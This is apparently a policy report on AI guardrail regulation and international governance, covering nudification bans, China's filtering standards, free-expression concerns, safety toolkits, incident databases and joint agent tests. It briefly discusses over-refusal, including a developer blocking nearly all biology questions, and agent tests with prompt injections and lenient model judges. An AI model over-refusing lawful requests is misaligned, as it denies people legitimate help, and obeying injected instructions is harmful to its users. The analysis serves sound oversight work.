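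Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU just after its ban on AI nudification began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too early to judge enforcement, but it illustrates a problem with relying on guardrails to stop nudification. A company that runs a mainstream image service can install a classifier because it wants to stop abuse, but the operator of a nudification site makes money from the images and has no reason to block them.

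In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, including 46 women, whom the sites depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. That count includes search records of pages that may never have contained an image. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Twenty-two members had a "gateway" page, which shows a person's biography or portrait beside a link to a nudification tool.

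Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models. They would also require app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. These measures don't depend on the offending site's cooperation, so they could affect operators that would never install a guardrail.

A legal requirement may lead cooperative providers to act sooner. Casper and Mindermann consider the science of preventing image-based abuse comparatively mature, and see the main obstacles as standardisation, adoption and how easily people can remove a model's safeguards.

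### China's filtering tests

China's interim measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report it to the authorities.

TC260 turned the general duties into specific controls and scores in a technical document of February 2024, and a national standard based on it followed in 2025. The 2024 document includes these requirements:

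| Item | Required level |
|---|---|
| Library of blocked keywords | At least 10,000 entries |
| Acceptable answers in a sample of at least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% |
| Refusals in a sample of at least 300 questions the service should refuse | At least 95% |
| Refusals in a sample of at least 300 questions the service should answer | At most 5% |

These scores apply to the whole service, so a provider can reach them through the model's training, separate guardrails or both. The last row limits over-refusal so that a provider can't pass the refusal test by refusing everything. Neither the EU AI Act nor the NIST framework has such a limit.

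The samples are so small that a service that refuses only 93% of the questions it should refuse would still, by chance, reach 95% on a sample of 300 about one time in ten. Each provider also compiles the question banks for its own assessment, so it can tune its service to those questions. Young's tests of guardrail models suggested that performance on familiar prompts can be a poor guide to performance on new ones.

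The keyword library requirement differs because it specifies the method, so even a provider with a much better classifier has to maintain 10,000 blocked terms.

Many of the banned subjects, such as ethnic hatred and invasion of privacy, resemble those in other countries' policies. But the first category is content that violates "core socialist values", including material that authorities consider an incitement to subvert state power or a threat to the country's image. A filter that meets this standard must therefore suppress some political speech, even when it is accurate.

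### Whether laws should name particular controls

A rule that names a specific control is easy to understand and check. Participants in NIST's workshops often did not know what to monitor, but a small firm told to keep logs for six months can do so without hiring a specialist, and an inspector can quickly verify that it has.

A binding rule also changes incentives, because companies can no longer gain an advantage over competitors by omitting guardrails that mainly protect other people. Casper and Mindermann add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so research will not help unless companies have stronger reasons to use it.

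The opposing concern is that a rule can keep a control in use after experts stop recommending it. For example, many organisations used to make staff change their passwords every few months. NIST advised against routine changes in 2017, partly because they led people to choose weak, predictable variations. In 2022, the payment card industry's security standard still included a change every 90 days as one of two options for accounts protected only by a password.

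Rules about guardrails could become outdated faster than password rules did. A law written in 2023 might well have required classifiers for both prompts and responses, since the main tools of the time screened text. A company could have fully complied and still left its agent free to send money or delete files. It might also have bought the cheapest classifier available, because any classifier, good or bad, would have met the requirement.

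The case for naming a specific control in a standard or law is strongest when the control does not depend on recognising harmful content. Logs, restricted permissions and a stop mechanism outside the agent come from older security practice and should remain useful as models change. Casper and Mindermann also found more ready-made, compatible tools for principles inherited from security engineering than for newer principles. Requiring these controls by law seems unlikely to lock in bad practice.

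Classifiers are better suited to rules that specify results. Such a rule could set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false positive rate on unpublished examples, for a stated use and kind of attacker, and require regular retests. The EU has taken a related approach to labelling AI-generated content. Jarovsky explains that providers must mark it in a machine-readable format but have some choice about how.

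Rules about results have drawbacks too. Somebody has to write new test questions, and a small deployer can't afford thousands of them, so it makes more sense for the supplier to pay for the main test and for the deployer to check a few hundred of its own cases. Tests can also become outdated, especially if developers start training models to pass them. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from other fields or from reasoning about incentives, so the best balance is still a matter of judgement.

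### The free-expression objection

Critics of mandatory filters argue that such filters can restrict lawful speech, either because governments intend them to, as with China's political categories, or by mistake. Even when the law has a good purpose, a classifier meant to block sexual content may also block health advice, art or a survivor's account of abuse.

Fines can make wrongful refusals more common, because a higher cost for each missed violation lowers the best threshold for blocking. Suppose an image service loses £1 when it wrongly refuses a customer and expects to lose £1,000, including possible fines, when it misses a violation. By the earlier formula, its best threshold is about 0.001, so it would refuse some requests that are 99.9% likely to be lawful. Counting another £19 for the customer's lost expression would raise the threshold to about 0.02, but the service has no financial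 reason to count that loss unless the law or its customers make it.

The nudification ban is hard to enforce with a classifier because it depends on consent, which a classifier can't detect from a picture. An adult may lawfully ask for a realistic nude image of herself, but the same request from somebody else would be illegal. Providers could try to verify identity and consent, but that would require collecting sensitive data, so many will probably refuse all such requests. That is a fairly small loss compared with the harm the ban addresses. The same caution would be much more damaging under a rule about extremism or misinformation, because lawful news and debate closely resemble the banned material.

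In 2022, the EU's highest court upheld a copyright rule that in practice requires large platforms to filter what users upload. But it held that a filter that might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. The case did not concern AI-generated answers, so it is unclear how far its reasoning would apply to chatbots.

Deadlines can have a similar effect to fines. Shultz and colleagues praise American and British rules that require platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the American law because it expected the deadline to push platforms to use automated filters that also remove lawful material.

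Developers already restrict lawful speech voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it blocked nearly all biology questions at the launch of Fable 5. Customers could switch to another company's model, but they would lose that option if the law required every provider to apply the same filter. A mandatory filter therefore needs a narrower definition of what to block than a voluntary one, a limit on wrongful blocks, and a way to appeal to a person. Requirements for restricted permissions or a stop mechanism raise far less concern because neither involves judging what someone has written.

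## Awareness efforts, toolkits and shared software

To follow a standard, an organisation must know about it and have someone who can turn it into working controls. Governments, non-profits and companies have published guides, catalogues and free software to help with both. These efforts are hard to evaluate because the published figures are mostly counts of participants, entries or users rather than problems prevented.

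### Canada's toolkit for small firms

Canada's industry department, ISED, wrote the *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)* to help businesses with fewer than 250 employees apply the principles of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023. The G7 wrote those principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, so a shop that uses a chatbot needs some help interpreting them.

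ISED drew on an online workshop in July 2025 and a follow-up survey, which together had more than 260 participants from 26 countries. They came from governments, non-profits, universities and companies of all sizes, so their views may not be typical of small firms. Participants most often named three of the 11 principles as hard for small firms to apply: managing risks throughout a system's life, dealing with problems after release, and adopting technical standards.

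The toolkit's advice on controls is brief:

- Before using an AI tool, consider what could go wrong and whether AI suits the task.
- For a riskier use, buy from a trusted supplier that has taken steps such as testing the system and explaining how to use it.
- Monitor the system in use. If a customer-service chatbot keeps giving wrong information, or people can turn it to other purposes, the firm may need the developer's help.
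- Choose suppliers whose products conform to AI standards.

This is sensible, and a firm with ten employees is probably better off buying a well-guarded product than building its own guardrails. But ISED doesn't explain filters, data masking or limits on agents, or suggest how many replies to check. A shop owner who followed the advice might notice the chatbot promising refunds the shop doesn't give, without learning that a guardrail could check those promises. Participants also said they often lacked the technical expertise to put the guidance into practice. ISED responds mainly by listing more than a dozen other resources, and a small firm would need time and some expertise to choose between them.

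ISED gives no figures for how many firms have used the toolkit or what they changed afterwards. A government could measure the toolkit's effect by giving it to a random half of the firms in a training programme and inspecting every firm's AI settings six months later. If 20% of firms without the toolkit and 30% of firms with the toolkit had a working guardrail, a trial with about 290 firms in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

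### What a search of the OECD catalogue finds

ISED recommends the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* for finding suppliers with trustworthy practices, but the catalogue isn't designed to verify those practices. Anyone can submit a tool, including its vendor. Software also adds popular projects from GitHub, and ChatGPT fills in some of the categories for later review. The OECD writes that its staff vet submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but a disclaimer on the same page describes the tools as "not vetted or endorsed". Perhaps staff check the descriptions without testing the tools, but a buyer could easily assume the tools had been tested.

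OECD's *AIShield GuArdIan* is an entry for a product that screens text entering and leaving applications built on language models. The entry promises that businesses can adopt the technology "without concerns about security breaches". No filter can justify that promise, since even the better guardrails miss some harmful prompts.

Another entry, OECD's *LLM Vulnerability scanner and guardrails*, describes a scanner that covers over 7,700 vulnerabilities and a guardrail that generates rules to block the ones found. The 7,700 figure doesn't measure the share of attacks that the guardrail stops. Neither entry gives a detection rate or false positive rate, and neither has any "use cases", the catalogue's name for accounts by people who have used a tool.

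The catalogue has also drawn criticism over other kinds of tools. In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed AI governance tools from around the world for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit. They found 15 catalogue entries that used or mentioned contested methods for measuring fairness or explaining a model's decisions, according to Andrews in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*. Karine Perset of the OECD agreed with their concerns but told Andrews that the organisation could not vet every tool.

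François and colleagues overstate this research when they cite it as showing that many of the catalogue's tools use faulty or discredited methods. Some of the 15 entries only mentioned such a method, and the criticism did not concern guardrails. The research does show that questionable methods can spread through a respected list.

### GRASP, a map from risks to solutions

GRASP (Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness) lets users start from a risk, instead of a product, and follow links to possible solutions. Runtime monitoring, for example, appears under both discrimination and loss of control. The OECD's *AI safety solutions mapping* describes GRASP as a project of the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai, with research partners that include the French safety centre CeSIA.

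This order suits a deployer that doesn't yet know which guardrail it needs. Each solution article also has a section on limitations, unlike the two guardrail entries in the OECD catalogue.

Hodes and Corruble (2025), in *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape*, say the database has about 80 articles and mainly lists solutions, without comprehensively evaluating how well they work. ITEdgeNews' *GRASP launch world's first AI safety solutions platform* reports more than 80 types of risk and over 200 solutions. These figures could be consistent if some articles cover several solutions.

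Hodes and Corruble suggest that policymakers look for risks with few or no linked solutions when deciding what to fund. With so few articles, however, a gap may only mean that nobody has written the article yet. The update schedule depends on funding. The published report has a placeholder where the platform's web address should be, which probably made the platform harder to find.

### Sorting the free filters

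Deployers have plenty of free software to choose from. In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought more than 45 AI experts and practitioners to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. In the proceedings, François and colleagues sort 20 safety filters into three types: 15 language models that act as safeguards, four programmable guardrails, such as NeMo Guardrails, and one classifier that uses older machine-learning methods. The categories are a little loose, since the programmable group includes Lynx, a 70-billion-parameter model for detecting false answers.

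Their table is more useful for showing what was missing in early 2025:

| Feature listed by François and colleagues | Filters, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Works only in English | 13 |
| Accepts images | 1 |
| Gives a reason for its decisions | 2 |
| Lets the deployer customise it | 13 |
| Has a licence that rules out commercial use | 3 |

The participants considered the lack of clear guidance a major barrier to adoption and proposed a practical "cookbook" for developers. Without a standard way to evaluate filters, developers also have to run their own tests. For example, researchers found that Perspective API, a Google classifier for online comments, appeared to block more content in German than in other languages.

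The research agenda has five parts: involving affected communities, improving classifiers, mapping open tools, making agents safer, and identifying harms that existing lists omit. Singapore's LionGuard, which GovTech trained mostly on comments from local forums, illustrates the value of local input.

The agenda informed the French government's AI summit in February 2025, but the proceedings don't show whether developers have used the table to choose a filter. The table also became outdated quickly. It lacks gpt-oss-safeguard and IBM's Granite Guardian, which both appear in another online list, *Functional Mapping of the Safety Tooling Landscape*.

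### ROOST and Microsoft's toolkit

Columbia and Mozilla also helped launch ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that distributes free safety software. Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) reports that the initiative raised more than $27 million and names Alphabet, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord as the companies behind it.

ROOST's main tools are Osprey, which applies a platform's rules to activity in real time, and Coop, where staff review flagged material. Discord built and donated Osprey, according to Columbia SIPA's *ROOST Announces Coop and Osprey*. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* lists Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users, and ROOST reports that Osprey processes more than 50 million events a day. This is good evidence of use, but it doesn't show how much abuse Osprey stops or how many innocent users it affects.

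Osprey and Coop mainly suit online platforms. A deployer with an AI assistant may get more from the ROOST Model Community, which brings together people who use open safety models. One of those models is Shieldstral, a classifier for text and images from the French company Mistral. Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* describes it as suitable for checking both inputs and outputs. Another model, PolicyLM, takes the deployer's policy as input and scores several categories in one pass. It has only 1.7 billion parameters, so it should need far less computing power than gpt-oss-safeguard.

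In November 2026, ROOST announced independent research into the accuracy of tools that detect child sexual abuse material. François and colleagues had found that existing filters mostly compare images with digital fingerprints of known material, so they miss new or AI-generated images. Buyers can't easily test the tools' accuracy themselves because possessing test images is illegal in many countries. The research should also produce a guide to evaluating the tools, which could help buyers more than another list of products.

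Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checks an agent's actions against rules that programmers write as code. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) cites OWASP's list of risks for agents as part of the background. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* reports that the toolkit has seven packages, which teams can install separately, and 20 tutorials. Microsoft plans to transfer the project to a foundation, which could reassure deployers that don't want to depend on one company.

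*Governing AI Agents at Runtime*, the abstract of a talk about the toolkit, says the toolkit runs a policy check before "every tool call, message, and action". Actual coverage depends on how the deployer sets up the toolkit. In the guardscope tests, one setup that included Microsoft's gateway left more than half of the agent's actions unchecked.

Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit* has about 6,180 GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks, and 1,105 forks, or copies of the code. These figures suggest strong interest among programmers, but people can star or copy a project without running it.

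### Incident databases

A specific AI failure may persuade a manager more than a general warning. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 because the airline's website chatbot had misinformed him about refunds on bereavement fares. The case is in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such incidents maintained by a non-profit. A shop owner who reads about it can see why a chatbot's answers on refunds need checking.

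Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and editors group reports about the same event. Most reports are news articles. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find news of incidents and hazards, which are events that could have led to harm. ISED recommends the monitor to small firms because they can filter it by country, industry and severity to see what has gone wrong in similar businesses.

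Both collections rely on the news, so they are poor guides to how common a problem is. If 1,000 incidents happened in each of two years, and journalists covered 2% of them in the first year and 6% in the second, a database would show a rise from 20 to 60 even though only the coverage had changed. Journalists are also more likely to report a death or a famous company's embarrassment than loan applications that a small lender wrongly rejected. Their articles seldom explain which guardrails the company had, so readers may not learn what would have prevented the harm.

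In 2024 MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, started a scheme for organisations to share anonymised reports of AI incidents. The scheme can include cases that never reached the news, but it depends on companies being willing to report them, and participants in NIST's workshops thought companies had little incentive to do so. For all three efforts, the number of entries or visitors does not show whether anyone installed a guardrail as a result.

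### Telling marketing from independent advice

Companies that sell guardrails also raise awareness of them, often in more practical detail than governments do. Splunk's guide, for example, lists typical delays for different kinds of check, while ISED's toolkit does not. But sellers have little reason to tell a small business that its chatbot's built-in safeguards are enough. One way to judge a guide is by whether its advice would be useful without the product.

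A catalogue entry on an official website may be the seller's own description, so the publisher's name can be misleading. Sellers can then advertise the listing. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software and audits, announced that the OECD had "accepted" several of its tools, and called them "approved". A buyer could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the OECD had tested them. OWASP's *AI Security Landscape*, a directory of commercial and free products, carries a notice that a listing is not an endorsement.

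Buyers should therefore check the evidence for each claim. Brown argues that independent assurance needs a requirement precise enough to test, a description of the conditions the system will face, and structured tests that include attacks. The results should also make sense to someone with no stake in the outcome. Brown's company sells this kind of work, but a buyer can ask any supplier for the same things.

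A seller's claim that a guardrail "blocks 99% of attacks" means little unless the buyer knows how many acceptable requests it blocked at the same threshold. The buyer also needs to know who chose the attacks and whether the guardrail's developers had seen them before.

It is a good sign when a supplier explains what its product can't do, as Microsoft does by publishing a list of its toolkit's limitations. Brown also describes Proof-of-Guardrail, a system from Sahara Labs AI that produces cryptographic evidence that a particular guardrail ran. The system's developers acknowledge that the guardrail may still make mistakes, but a less careful seller could present the same evidence as proof of safety. A buyer can try any of these products in record-only mode before relying on it.

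## What international bodies do and could do

No international body that works on AI can order a company to install a guardrail, so these bodies influence companies and governments in other ways, such as agreeing standards, running tests, publishing reports and spending money. So far they have done more on general principles and on testing models than on runtime guardrails.

### The SAFE project

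The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that became part of the OECD in mid-2024, ran a project called Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE). The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *SAFE Project* describes a plan to map the organisations working on AI safety solutions, assess how well those solutions work, and then present them to member countries. The centre invited about 400 experts and selected 18, who first met in October 2024. The work ended that December.

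Three months was enough for little more than the first step. One result was GRASP, the map from risks to solutions. The other was a report dated June 2025. Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models*, make eight recommendations:

1. Pursue AI safety together with fairness and human rights.
2. Give the international network of AI safety institutes a coordination mechanism that can survive geopolitical changes.
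3. Treat AI safety as the basis of future society.
4. Protect human creativity as a human right.
5. Prevent free speech from turning into radicalisation, if necessary through stricter enforcement on social media.
6. Monitor the development of AI agents more closely.
7. Report incidents in ways that suit each system.
8. Work towards standards that make AI reliable.

The second, sixth, seventh and eighth are relevant to guardrails, but none specifies a control or an acceptable error rate. The sixth goes furthest, since under it governments would "challenge companies to stop their developments" of agents. Developers now sell agents to millions of people, so limiting what agents may do is a more realistic aim.

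The report also has little official weight. GPAI planned it before joining the OECD, and neither organisation's members approved it. OECD's *GPAI SAFE project report* (2025) states that its opinions are the authors' own. A government can cite the recommendations as expert advice, but not as something other governments have agreed to.

### Terms and standards

Cortés and colleagues found that technologists, regulators and policymakers use words such as "safety" and "explainability" in different senses, and they see shared definitions as a first step. The meaning of "guardrail" also varies, and in Australia's voluntary standard it means a management principle. Test scores can be just as confusing if organisations count different things as a success.

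ISO and IEC, which publish international standards, are a natural place to settle definitions. National standards bodies, including those of the United States and China, negotiate in the ISO/IEC joint committee on AI. So far the committee has contributed mainly to vocabulary and management processes. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, does not require any particular guardrail.

Standards for agents are less developed. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, found that no formal standard specified guardrails for "autonomous, self-modifying behaviour", how agents should communicate with each other, or how they should connect securely to tools. Companies and programmers had written their own specifications instead. The report suggested that ITU and ISO/IEC could form a joint group to produce a reference architecture, a list of risks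 and a test framework. ETSI's 2026 standard has since filled part of the gap by covering logs and permissions for AI systems in general.

In July 2026, ITU announced a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents (ITU, 2026). If a customer's own agent asks the bank in the earlier examples for a £240 refund, the bank needs to know whose agent it is, whether the customer authorised the request, and up to what amount. According to ITU's terms of reference for the group, members could propose an architecture for enforcing decisions about such requests while an agent runs, including policy decision points like those that already check tool calls in some products.

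The group's remit is narrow, however. It excludes AI governance and the protocols that agents use, and the runtime architecture is only an example of what members might propose. The group prepares definitions, designs and a list of gaps but does not write standards. ITU's security group or another organisation can then develop this work. ITU scheduled the first meeting for November 2026 in Paris and the second for January 2027 in Geneva.

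Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the security group, told ITU that companies had "absolutely no model" for securing agents in an interoperable way and relied on each provider's own solution. He has an interest in standards work, but deployers do face this problem. A bank that moves its agents from Microsoft to AWS, for example, may have to rewrite its tool-call rules.

### Joint tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, mostly governments' AI institutes, from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The UK coordinates it. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that members agreed then to change both its name and its mandate.

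The network has published three joint tests, and the third, in July 2025, was on agents. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the fraud and leaks tests, which used simulated tools and had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, some contained a prompt injection, and others were harmless but easy to handle badly, such as posting a file of tweets when one of them included a password. An agent failed if it refused a harmless task outright, so it could not have scored well by refusing everything.

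People judged about 40% of the results in English to be safe. The best score in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. Scores were slightly higher in English overall, but not for every model or type of task. A score of 40% on 156 tasks has a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points, which means that small gaps between languages could be due to chance.

The researchers also had two other models judge the agents' actions. These models disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of tasks, and in most languages they were more lenient than people were. Deployers that use a model to review an agent's tool calls may have the same problem, although giving the reviewer a better policy might help.

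The tests do not show how well guardrails work, because the organisers used very few of them to observe the models' own behaviour. The institutes could use the same tasks to test guardrails. They would run each agent with and without a guardrail, then report separately how many harmful actions the guardrail stopped and how many harmless tasks it spoiled.

Such a test would also need new questions, because the institutes put the prompts from their second exercise online, where developers can train on them. Speakers at a seminar held by the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC), which advises the trade forum APEC, suggested treating tests like school exams, by publishing practice questions and keeping the official ones secret (PECC, *Responsible Adoption of General-Purpose AI*).

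In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. It covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and keeping logs, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute also published advice on testing whole AI systems instead of models alone, which is necessary for testing guardrails. The network plans to work on agents next.

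### Languages with fewer resources

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows why the choice of languages matters. It reports a test of a small Llama model on 75 harmful requests. The model gave no unsafe replies in English, but 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. If the true rate in English were also 9.3%, the chance of seeing none in 75 would be less than one in 1,000. The test used machine translation, and a small version of Llama Guard labelled the replies, so errors in either could have affected the size of the gap.

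Translating a prompt is not enough to make a good test. In the second exercise, Canada's institute assessed Cantonese replies and found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* described nothing illegal, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* therefore recommends adapting prompts to each language and culture. That requires people who know the local law and slang, as GovTech found when it built LionGuard.

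Those people don't necessarily control the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the documented role of every institute in the three exercises. Kenya wrote new tasks on phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, but India isn't a member of the network and Kenya has no documented model runs in any of the exercises.

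Canada also has no documented model runs, so a shortage of money doesn't fully explain this. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead part of the work.

The cybersecurity tests show a way to share the work. Institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia all ran the models, starting from the same settings, and then varied one setting at a time. Running everything in one place still has an advantage, because small differences in method can change the results.

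### Comparable public reports

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) has the most developed international system for public reporting. Under a framework the OECD launched in February 2025, companies describe how they apply the process's code of conduct, and the OECD publishes their reports. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first reports, from 19 organisations, and its *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed submissions from 20.

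The organisations covered by the OECD (2025) included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, NTT and Fujitsu. The OECD found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools for understanding how models behave. This is useful background for a buyer, but it doesn't establish whose guardrails work better, because a company can truthfully report adversarial testing whether its guardrail misses 5% or 50% of attacks.

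Kerry, Kornbluh and colleagues (2026) call the framework "a significant advancement in international AI governance". It at least creates a public record that customers and journalists can compare with a company's later conduct. But reporting is voluntary, and companies with weak safeguards have the least reason to take part.

The OECD has since simplified the reporting process. Yasushi Masaki, its deputy secretary-general, told IT-Online that the new version would particularly help small and medium-sized firms. Organisations can submit reports at any time, and those received by September 1, 2026 will feed into the next review, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

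A shorter form should attract more companies but could also produce vaguer answers. A few standard figures would help buyers more than long descriptions. For each guardrail, a company could give:

- the policy and threshold it tested
- the detection rate and false positive rate, with the languages covered
- who wrote the test, and whether the developer had seen it
- which of an agent's actions the guardrail can check

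Companies may object that such figures help attackers or mislead readers when policies differ. They could publish the error rates and give exact thresholds only to an independent tester. Differences in policy are harder to overcome, so the figures would be comparable only where companies had used the same test.

### Reviewing the evidence at the UN

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel supplies evidence and the Dialogue discusses it (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Governments, companies, researchers and civil society can take part in the Dialogue, but they do not negotiate treaties there. The UN gave the process no new money from its regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and existing staff.

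The first Dialogue took place over two days in Geneva in July 2026. The next will be in New York in May 2027, according to Aragba-Akpore (2026). ITU's *From principles to practice* (2026) says the Geneva meeting "set the stage" for cooperation. That is a modest result, as one would expect from a forum with no power to negotiate.

Camelli and de Mooij want the first two Dialogues to produce a roadmap that includes a common framework for testing frontier models and minimum rules on documentation. That is ambitious for a meeting that lasts two days a year. The panel might be better suited to a smaller task, such as reviewing which guardrails have worked in independent tests, in which languages and against what kind of attacker. Buyers now rely heavily on sellers' figures, and many governments have no experts of their own to check them. An annual review would miss some recent products, but the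 panel could still use it to warn against common mistakes, such as confusing high accuracy with a high detection rate.

### Paying for open tools

In a September 2025 addendum, Cortés and colleagues complain that governments do too little to fund open models and datasets, which leaves most safeguards to private companies. ROOST's free safety tools, for example, depend on a fund that technology companies set up.

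An international fund could help pay for tests that would benefit several countries but that none would pay for alone. Suppose a good set of Swahili test questions costs £300,000 and would save each of ten countries £50,000. Together they would save £500,000, but each would prefer to let the others pay.

PECC's September 2024 seminar looked at ways to build a commercial market as well. PECC's American and French committees brought officials, researchers, companies and investors to California for two days to discuss AI regulation. One of the topics was "AI assurance technology", meaning products and services that reduce the risks of AI. The seminar's proposals include:

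- funding research on monitoring, robustness and explaining models' decisions, and turning the results into international standards
- announcing legal requirements early and for specific uses, so that suppliers know what to build
- supporting new companies through grants, prizes, incubators and public-private funds
- accrediting independent evaluators

The convenors wrote these ideas and revised them after the discussions. Participants did not necessarily agree with them. One of the two convenors, Nicolas Miailhe, runs PRISM Eval, a company that tests AI models, so he could gain from the market he wants to build.

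A group of investors and civil society organisations estimated that this market could reach about $276 billion a year by 2030. The estimate assumes average growth of 108% a year, which implies a market of roughly $3.4 billion in 2024. At 50% a year, the market would reach only about $39 billion by 2030. The total also includes secure hardware, audits and tools for authenticating content, so it is a poor guide to future spending on guardrails. Even a large market might not serve languages whose speakers have little money, and public funding could make the most difference there.

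### Help for poorer countries

Onoe (2026) writes in *AI for Good 2026* that only 32 countries have data centres that specialise in AI. Developing countries other than China have half of the world's internet users but less than 10% of its data centre capacity. A ministry in one of these countries may have to send citizens' messages to a guardrail hosted abroad.

Adan and colleagues studied 12 African AI evaluation projects and found that all of them relied on time-limited resources. One project, by Sunbird AI in Uganda, needed only about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips for part of its work. A study of fetal scans from five African countries ran on one consumer-grade chip, but institutions outside Africa designed and analysed it. Skilled staff and control over the work were scarcer than hardware in these cases, so more computers would not solve every problem.

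Short grants are particularly ill-suited to supporting guardrails, which need retesting whenever a model or supplier changes. Adan and colleagues recommend giving institutions several years of funding, their own computing power and the authority to set priorities. Kenya's institute already has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing facility of its own.

Existing programmes offer more advice than money. UNESCO has worked with nearly 60 countries, mostly in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America, to assess how ready they are for AI and draft plans. ITU runs a training coalition and has opened a lab to help developing countries with skills, standards and policy. Camelli and de Mooij propose regional centres, shared computing, multilingual datasets and a voluntary trust fund, but governments would have to pay for them. Guides like Canada's toolkit for small firms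 are much less expensive to share, but someone still has to turn their advice into working settings.

### Sharing incidents

Computer security teams in different countries have long warned each other about attacks, and Cortés and colleagues want AI safety institutes to do the same. If a prompt injection defeats a bank's guardrail in Singapore, a bank in Kenya that receives the warning could update its own guardrail before it is attacked.

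The main obstacles are confidential data, different reporting formats and weak incentives to report. MITRE's scheme for anonymised reports, which more than 15 companies including Microsoft, Intel and JPMorgan Chase helped to develop, partly addresses confidentiality. The OECD is working on shared definitions as part of its incident monitor. Neither effort gives a company much reason to admit a failure, although a promise not to use the report against it might help.

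Better reports would also include how much a system was used. Cortés and colleagues recommend borrowing measures from engineering, such as the mean time between failures. If the bank's assistant handles 300,000 messages in 30 days and makes six wrong refunds, it fails on average once every five days, or once per 50,000 messages. A shop's assistant that makes six wrong refunds in 3,000 messages has 100 times the failure rate per message, but a database that only counts incidents would show six for both.

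These measures work best for faults that occur at a fairly steady rate. They work less well for attacks, because someone who finds a weakness may use it hundreds of times in an hour. Institutes would therefore need to share details of serious weaknesses privately and quickly, then publish the general lesson after suppliers have had time to respond.

### Conditions on what they buy

International bodies also use AI, so they can ask for better guardrails without waiting for a treaty. PECC's seminar proposals include using procurement standards to create demand. Camelli and de Mooij suggest minimum rules for how governments buy AI, audit it and keep people in charge of it. These rules would also apply to private contractors.

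Suppose a UN agency wants an assistant to answer refugees' questions in Swahili and Farsi. It could require suppliers to:

- report error rates in both languages on questions they hadn't seen
- list the actions their guardrails check
- give notice before changing a model or threshold

If the agency published the results, a small country's ministry could use them when choosing its own supplier. The contract would also give suppliers a paying customer for better monitoring features.

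The agency would need staff who can judge the evidence, which is harder than asking for a certificate. Long requirements could also exclude small suppliers, including local ones that know the language best. Paying for the test centrally would reduce that problem.

### The case for acting internationally

Institutes can save a lot of effort by sharing work. In the network's second exercise, they translated over 6,000 prompts, and each institute checked results in one to three languages. An institute working alone would have had to find native speakers of every language.

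Services also cross borders in ways that national rules can't fully control. A Kenyan bank may use an American model with a guardrail hosted in a European data centre. When US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, customers everywhere lost access. International cooperation wouldn't have prevented the suspension, but common interfaces would make it easier to switch suppliers without rebuilding every guardrail.

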